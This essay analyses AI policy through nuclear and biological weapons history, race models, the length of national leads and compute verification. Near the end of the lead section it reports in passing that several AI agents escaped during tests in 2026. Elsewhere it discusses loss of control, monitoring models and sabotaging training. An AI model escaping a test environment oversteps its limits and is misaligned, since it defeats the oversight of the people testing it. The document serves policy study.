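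On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl ran a test with almost all the control rods raised. When they pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated some 116,000 people that year. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers, and contaminated milk probably caused a large share of them.

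The operators had also put the reactor into a dangerous state, so knowing about the rods might not have saved them. But the design fault could be fixed. After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the rods on the remaining RBMK reactors, added neutron-absorbing material and made the shutdown system faster.

Foreign experts were also slow to find the fault while the Soviet government controlled the evidence. In August 1986, Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken the rules, and the advisory group's first report mostly accepted this account. The group put much more of the blame on the design only six years later, after new reports from Soviet investigators.

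### Operators who inspect each other

Companies can also fail to share warnings when no security agency is involved. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his colleagues to warn other plants, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

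American nuclear companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every two years or so, it sends a team that includes staff from other plants to watch the operators at work, inspect equipment and talk to employees. The team grades the plant, and the chief executives hear how their rivals did. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO also circulates reports of faults, so that operators in Pennsylvania learn about a stuck valve in Ohio. After Chernobyl, operators from around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), at a meeting in Moscow in May 1989.

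American plants improved a great deal after 1979. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, the country's reactors went from producing 56 per cent of their maximum possible output to 88 per cent. We can't tell from these numbers how much of the improvement came from peer review. The government also tightened its rules and ordered new equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and every American operator joined INPO, so there was no comparison group.

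Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, provides more direct evidence. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees recounts how INPO repeatedly criticised the plant's management with little effect. In March 1987, government regulators shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO told the owner that its top management was the problem, and the company's chairman and president left within months. INPO helped change who ran the plant, but only after a regulator with legal power had closed it.

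Peer review also missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had caught the damage in time. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant belonged to WANO before the 2011 disaster, but WANO's reviews had concentrated on how staff ran their plants. WANO later expanded the reviews to cover emergency preparations and some aspects of design.

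INPO's full reports are confidential. Operators may speak more openly because of this, but people living near a plant can't read the reviewers' findings. INPO's record therefore supports telling competent outsiders about faults, but provides little evidence on whether telling everyone would help. AI companies may also be less willing to share than nuclear operators were. In 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies and lost little by helping each other, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.

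### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

People remember Chernobyl and Castle Bravo because they went badly, and nobody has a list of the attacks that secrecy prevented. These two cases therefore can't show whether secret programmes are usually more dangerous than open ones.

The US Navy's nuclear submarines suggest that a secret programme can be safe. Their reactor designs are secret, yet the Navy reports no reactor accident since its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. Civilian experts with security clearances reviewed the designs, and the programme was famous for forcing staff to report problems. The Soviet navy was also secretive, but it had several deadly reactor accidents. Secrecy seems to be most dangerous when it also keeps bad news from the people who could act on it.

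The differences between reactors and AI models support arguments for both secrecy and openness. A terrorist could do little with a description of the Chernobyl control rods, but criminals can use a description of how to get around an AI model's safeguards the day it is published. On the other hand, a reactor design may stay in use for 40 years, so a slow correction can still prevent accidents, while a frontier model may be obsolete in one year, so news of a fault would be useless if it took 15 years to reach the right person.

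Some information is dangerous even when its publication serves the public. On 12 August 1945, the US government released a report by the physicist Henry Smyth so that citizens could discuss atomic weapons. Smyth left out the method for detonating the plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still found his report useful. An AI developer could likewise disclose that its model gives dangerous help with biology but withhold the questions and answers that prove it. If a fault can be fixed, the developer can first tell the people who need to fix it and publish the details later.

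### What each participant needs to see

Very few of the people who could make frontier AI safer need their own copy of the weights.

| Participant | Needs to see | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The project's safety staff | All test results and incident reports, including those from other labs | Personal copies of the weights |
| Independent examiners | The unreleased model, its internal workings and the raw test data | A copy to take away |
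| Organisations that use the model | Known faults, warning signs and how to shut it down | How the developer trained it |
| Other governments | Test results, the size of training runs and urgent warnings | Weights and training methods |
| Legislators | Safety decisions, internal disagreements and who overruled whom | Details that would help someone build or steal the model |
| The public and citizens' panels | The rules, the estimated risks and a plain account of incidents | Instructions for causing harm |

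Safety staff need to be able to force an answer to their concerns, since Sandia's engineers reported theirs for years without getting one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a process that must resolve each complaint, with a representative who speaks for the employee so that the employee can stay anonymous. Reports of dangerous AI abilities would go to the internal auditors and a separate risk team as well as to the project's leaders. She would also consider protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

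Independent examiners need more access than any other outsiders because some tests examine a model's internal workings, which requires the weights. The examiners could run those tests under supervision at the developer's secure site and take away only the results. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent examiners inside AI companies, like those at large banks and nuclear plants. These examiners would need to choose their own tests, because if the developer selected the evidence, they would be in the same position as the experts in Vienna in 1986.

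Other governments mainly need to know whether a model could harm them and whether its owner is keeping its promises. Test results can't prove that the owner is keeping its promises, because a state can show inspectors one project and hide another, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons.

The public needs to know the rules that officials apply, and those rules are rarely useful to a thief. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, reported in October that the US government had not published its framework for AI models. It was unclear which models the framework covered or whether companies could still share them with foreign governments.

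Somebody also has to decide which facts are too dangerous to release. The Atomic Energy Commission decided what to release about the fallout from its own nuclear tests, so it could hide its mistakes as well as its bomb designs. An AI project would need a reviewer outside its chain of command, with a security clearance and a technical staff, who could read what the project had withheld and order it to inform the people at risk.

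## Whether a national lead buys time for safety

Governments guard model weights partly to stay ahead of their rivals, and many people who want the United States to stay ahead say its lead would also make AI safer. A country far ahead could pause for a few months to fix a dangerous problem and still finish first. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, researchers from IFP, an American think tank, recommend extending the lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks".

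Critics reply that trying to get far ahead leaves less time for safety, because rivals can see the attempt and may respond by cutting their own precautions, stealing the leader's work or attacking its data centres. Both sides could be right, since a long lead could be valuable even if the effort to get one made everybody less safe.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

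The model also includes enmity, which measures from 0 to 1 how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. With enmity at 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and with enmity at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader's is 0.2 higher, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values the other's success half as much as its own. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win by dropping just below 0.6. It would then have nearly a 60 per cent chance of success, worth about 0.6, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The runner-up would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay in front.

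The cutting stops when the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. If s is the leader's safety level, Δ its lead in capability and e the enmity, this happens when

s − Δ = s(1 − e)

The left side of the equation is what the runner-up gets by being just careless enough to win, and the right side is what it gets by letting the leader win. Solving for s gives Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can take every precaution, which is a safety level of 1.

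| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent, which supports the case for an American lead. But if the push for a longer lead also doubled enmity, the chance of disaster would return to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues treat lead and enmity as independent because the teams in their model get their capabilities by chance. A real country might get ahead by openly seeking military dominance, which would probably make its rivals fear its victory more.

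The number of teams also affects the risk. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.5 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. This supports merging rival projects, as long as the merger doesn't frighten those left out.

### When rivals know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, a higher maximum capability means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

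| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions because the rival could win by cutting its precautions slightly. A team that doesn't know its position would be accepting a definite increase in risk for an uncertain gain if it did the same. Once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals can raise or lower the risk, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much skill matters.

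This result is a reason for caution about transparency between rivals. If the United States and China published detailed comparisons of their best models that showed a near tie, both might hurry. But the result concerns only information about capability. The model doesn't cover what happens when a team discovers that its rival is more careful than it feared, because every team in the model already predicts the others' safety levels correctly. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent rivals from building enough trust to reach an agreement.

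They acknowledge that their model leaves out uncertain information, differences in enmity between teams, and changes over time. The model also has no theft, sabotage or negotiation, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a careless company in second place could have a serious accident while the leader was still running tests. The model's lead also can't be converted into months. A lead of 0.2 means the runner-up would have to set its safety level 0.2 below the leader's to catch up, and nobody knows what that would be for the United States and China.

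### How a rival might respond

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous. If China could steal the American project's work, the lead would disappear. If it couldn't, it would have a reason to attack before the Americans finished.

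They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. In the first, China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States has no need to race. In the second, the United States hides its project, but the project would probably be too big to keep secret. In the third, China holds back because it expects to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no spare months for safety.

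The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that China would attack. From 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union spied on it and hurried to build its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but they didn't do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government might react more strongly to superintelligence if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent permanently, but these cases suggest that a rival is more likely to steal technology and speed up its own work than to attack. Rendall and colleagues point to a less direct route to war, in which an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

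Katzke and Futerman's argument about loss of control applies whatever China does. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up, so a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid improvement. Researchers would then have little time to develop new ways of controlling the system, and existing methods might not work on a much more capable system. Each month of the lead would therefore improve safety least when the lead was most valuable militarily.

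They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Read in the usual order, the table in the paper gives the 2 points to the country that held back, but that would contradict the authors' definition.)

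With these numbers, rivals would not need to trust each other very much, because a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (about 11 per cent) that the other will. Let p be that chance. Holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 1/9.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning alone. If it were 9 points instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Above 10 points, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman value a lone victory so low because the winner might face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would protect democracy, so he would value it much more highly.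 They disagree more about what would happen after a victory than about how states behave.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Fear of a rival can still lead a country to build. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. It would go ahead, even though a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is terrible. But if it came to believe that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 per cent, by the same reasoning, it would stop.

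### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke China. China could see the site by satellite and reach it with missiles, and it would not wait for the United States to give it orders. But they think the threat of attack could keep the peace, because any state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to disable the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

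The rivals would start by spying. They could then have hackers or insiders secretly sabotage a model's training and, if that failed, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would be among the last steps. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is already the situation, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

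They propose several ways to stop such attacks from leading to a wider war. Governments would tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, and would build data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot business. If all this worked, fear of sabotage would slow every country down, including the leader.

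*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this balance depends on projects staying vulnerable. If they became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Much stronger protection against the theft of model weights could create this danger, because some of the measures that keep out spies would also keep out saboteurs.

Rivals would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Companies improve their models a little at a time, so no single version clearly shows that its owner is about to become unbeatable. Hendrycks and colleagues say that setting these thresholds is one of the problems with no neat solution. They also note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which would make sabotage harder to detect. But for the same reason, a government might mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and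 retaliate. A saboteur who corrupted a model's weights might also damage its safeguards, and the developer could release the model without noticing.

So far, the threat doesn't seem to have deterred anyone. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues counted several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aiming to eventually build superintelligence, and American companies have since built much stronger models. Other governments may not have seen these projects as bids for dominance, or may have lacked a reliable way to stop them. Either way, a government would be unwise to rely on MAIM to slow its rivals.

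### How many months the United States has

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that American leads are too short to justify giving up safety rules for speed. He says doing so makes sense only if leads last, rules slow developers down a lot and winning the race makes a country more secure, and he rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

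A gap in test scores doesn't show how long it would take to close. Two models may score within 2 per cent of each other because both are near full marks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, measures the gap in months. It cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The author would add about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

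China would be further behind if it couldn't learn from American models. ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which should give the American labs a lead of roughly 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese developers close half of that gap by training their models on American models' answers (distillation). They also save money by waiting for training materials to get cheaper and for American companies to show which methods work.

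These estimates make the lead look more durable than Abiri suggests, but a delay would still use it up quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If each month of American delay shortened the lead by a month, a lead of seven or nine months would be too short for that.

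A slowdown by American labs might also slow Chinese labs, which would have fewer new American models to learn from. Suppose American labs had a seven-month lead and worked at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If Chinese labs continued at full speed, the lead would shrink to one month. If having fewer models to learn from cut Chinese progress by a quarter, the United States would still be four months ahead.

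Limits on computing power could also shorten the American lead less than they seem to. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if each contributes equally to IFP's estimate of 13 months, each adds a little over three months. American labs could then give up half their computing power and lose about three months of the lead. This calculation is rough, and a new training method that needed fewer chips could make it wrong. But it shows why ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead.

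ChinaTalk argues that delays in releasing finished models are even less of a concern. If China gains about six months by following American companies, an extra six-month release delay might not shrink the real gap at all. But the companies would still build and use more powerful systems in private. A release delay would give testers more time to prevent misuse by customers, but it would do much less about an AI agent that escaped during a test, as several did in 2026.

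Most safety rules would slow AI development far less than a year-long pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures campaigners have asked for would affect the race by only 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. A government doesn't need a long lead to require tests and audits, though it might need one to stop development for a year.

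### Whether a leader would slow down

In the model, leaders always use their lead for safety because they have no other use for it. A real government could use it to build weapons or get even further ahead. The Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, isn't an encouraging precedent. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the project carried on at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason. The United States had another reason to hurry because it was still fighting Japan, but a country in the lead can usually find some reason to keep going quickly.

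American officials have not said that they would use a lead to slow down. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, as Abiri recounts. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", a belief that would give an official little reason to delay by even a month.

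The Chinese reaction was hostile too. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wanted the slowdown to preserve the American lead, which makes the plan more acceptable in Washington but less so in Beijing. In the race model's terms, the plan would protect the lead but risk raising enmity.

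People inside the companies have shown more interest in slowing down. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that September. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). These pauses show that leading developers can slow down without an order from a security agency, but they lasted weeks or months, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

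Amodei's company, Anthropic, shows how hard it is to lead without speeding up the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is encouraging its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad deal because even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate.

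A national lead also differs from a company's lead. In the race model, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over its closest rival, which for an American company is probably another American company. OpenAI could be nine months ahead of every Chinese lab and still feel unable to pause for two if Anthropic were only a month behind. Domestic rivals may fear each other's success less than they fear China's, but a very small lead can cancel out that advantage. With a lead of 0.05 and enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety level would be only 0.2. A government that wanted to use the national lead for safety would first have to stop its own companies from racing each other.

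### Pausing without knowing what rivals are doing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar complaint in a post on 30 November 2026. They said OpenAI was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They gave the September pause as an example and said it had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. They didn't say by how much, and a company that wants its competitors to follow the same rules has an interest in stressing the harm.

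They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise the limits as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. To cross the first, it would have to show that people could reliably monitor the model's behaviour, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have become more capable.

In the race model, requiring both teams to keep to a safety level of 0.9 would cut the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to 10 when the leader has an advantage of 0.2. The leader would still win, so neither team would lose its place by being careful.

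The measurements are a weaker part of the plan. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It published its own models' progress as a first step. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's private code.

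OpenAI has also started by publishing perplexity figures, the kind of information that Armstrong and colleagues found could be dangerous. Rivals can use these figures to judge how capable its models are, but the complaint was about not knowing how careful rivals are. A competitor that learned it was close behind might hurry, unless it also had good reason to believe that everyone would stop at the threshold.

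The runner-up would be tempted to break the 0.9 safety standard. With enmity of 0.5, it would get 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, if it obeyed the standard and let the leader win. If it secretly lowered its safety level to just under 0.7, it could win and get almost 0.7. OpenAI's post leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

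## Whether rival states could keep an agreement

If the United States kept to a safety limit and China secretly broke it, China would build the dangerous system and would probably have it first. Supporters of security-led development therefore argue that an agreement nobody can check restrains only the honest side. Democracies have the most reason to worry, because journalists, courts and opposition politicians make it hard for them to cheat for long.

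### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best example for those who doubt that rival states could keep an agreement. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

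The Soviet government responded by expanding its programme. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines while its institutes secretly worked for the military. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The United States voiced its suspicions in March 1980 but had no right to send inspectors. Soviet doctors were still telling American scientists the meat story in 1988, and some of the Americans, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city, and in 1994 they showed that most victims had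 lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

The West learned about Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British specialists visited four institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that the Soviet Union was working on biological weapons, although their hosts denied it. Inspectors might have reached the same conclusion years earlier, but they would have struggled to prove it because much of the equipment could also make vaccines.

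Inspections might also have calmed Soviet fears by showing that the United States was complying. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, recalls in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, after touring their former weapons sites.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of their own work.

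### What inspectors achieved elsewhere

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was far easier to check. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and made further visits at short notice. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

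American inspectors also spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while their Soviet and later Russian counterparts monitored a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile with a stage that closely resembled part of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner to tell them apart. They could check what left the factory without learning everything that happened inside.

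Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014, the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspections had helped both sides keep the agreement while they wanted it, but could not ensure that they would continue to want it.

Inspectors missed far more in Iraq. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to confirm that no declared nuclear material was missing. The inspectors did not look for material or work that Iraq hadn't declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council forced it to admit inspectors with much wider powers. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings that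 the earlier inspectors hadn't entered.

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol as a remedy in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear work and let inspectors into undeclared places at short notice. Inspectors can also swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

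Better detection of violations doesn't guarantee that other states will stop them. In 1992, samples from North Korea contradicted what it had told the IAEA about its plutonium. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had years of warning, but they never agreed on a response that stopped the programme.

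### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States made the most ambitious offer in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect all countries, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

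The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans still had bombs, but Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviets. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

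Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, thinks Stalin was determined to have his own bomb and would not have given it up for any plan proposed at the time. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), holds both governments responsible because neither would take the risks that the other required. Baruch's insistence on automatic punishment made the plan harder to accept than the American report it was based on.

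These explanations have different implications for AI. If Stalin would have refused any offer, negotiators should find out what a rival wants before designing an institution. If the order of steps was the obstacle, negotiators could divide an AI agreement into small exchanges, so that neither side had to give up its protection first. Under joint AI projects that leave the United States with most of the power, China would have to give up its protection first, as Baruch asked the Soviet Union to do.

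### Counting chips

Large AI projects are easier to find than a secret germ laboratory because they need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could give every chip a number, record its owner and send auditors to check that it is where the owner says it is.

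Data centres are also hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power the sites use. Smaller training runs are easier to hide, though. The table is based on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. These figures are roughly right for Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

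| Size of training run (calculations) | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

The largest run in the table would need as much electricity as a city, and the smallest about as much as a few hundred American homes. A limit of 10²⁷ would therefore be much easier to police than one of 10²⁴. Newer chips need less power for the same work, which makes runs of every size in the table easier to hide.

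Satellite images can't show what a data centre is computing, so Belfield describes a test for the chips themselves. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to random chips, and a chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared training run. If a company secretly used 10,000 of its 300,000 chips and the auditor challenged 100 at random, the chance of testing at least one of the 10,000 would be 1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. The auditor would still have to find out what a late chip was doing, since it might be processing customers' queries.

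But nobody can challenge a chip that isn't on the register. If a country had two million chips and the register missed 1 per cent of them, those 20,000 unregistered chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in less than five months. Iraq exploited this kind of weakness, and an AI agreement would need the same remedy, a right to search undeclared places.

China's own chip industry makes this harder. An agreement that relied on a few foreign suppliers would miss chips from Chinese factories unless China let inspectors count them there. Access to American chips, which Belfield proposes as a reward for joining, may also be becoming less attractive to China. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it could legally buy because it was building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should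 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

Employees could report activity that can't be detected from the machines. A large secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and an agreement could let inspectors interview them and protect those who report violations. If 500 people knew about a project and each independently had a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 63 per cent. Such estimates are unreliable for a police state, where people face similar dangers if they talk, so their decisions to stay silent aren't independent. Biopreparat employed far more than 500 people, yet some 15 years passed before a senior scientist defected.

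### What inspectors would miss

Better training methods would gradually make a fixed limit on computing power ineffective. If they cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that took 290,000 chips would take about 11,000 three years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring smaller and less visible data centres under inspection. Belfield accepts that his proposals would also be much less effective if developers learned to train large models across many distant sites.

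A finished model is even harder to track, because it can run on rented chips in almost any country. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number. They could then compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use to see whether the developer had swapped the model. But they would need to know where the model was running, and a user can make it more dangerous without changing the weights, for example by connecting it to new tools.

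*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the proposal for restricting frontier development first, shows how strict a limit has to be to last. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit. The agreement would also ban some research into better methods, which inspectors could check only indirectly, for instance by interviewing researchers. According to the proposal, these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but progress in AI could weaken them and the political will doesn't yet exist.

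Other tools are less ready. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a small processor to each AI chip, inside a case that shows or resists tampering. The processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. The paper calls the system technically challenging. The case would have to withstand months of attempts to open it by a government that owned the building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) also leaves to further research important questions about how to build such devices.

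Checking a chip's location is simpler. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that does this. But rivals may not trust each other's equipment. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China contained back doors. Both countries would need to be able to examine the design of an inspection device, and probably each would also need to be able to choose parts at random and take them apart.

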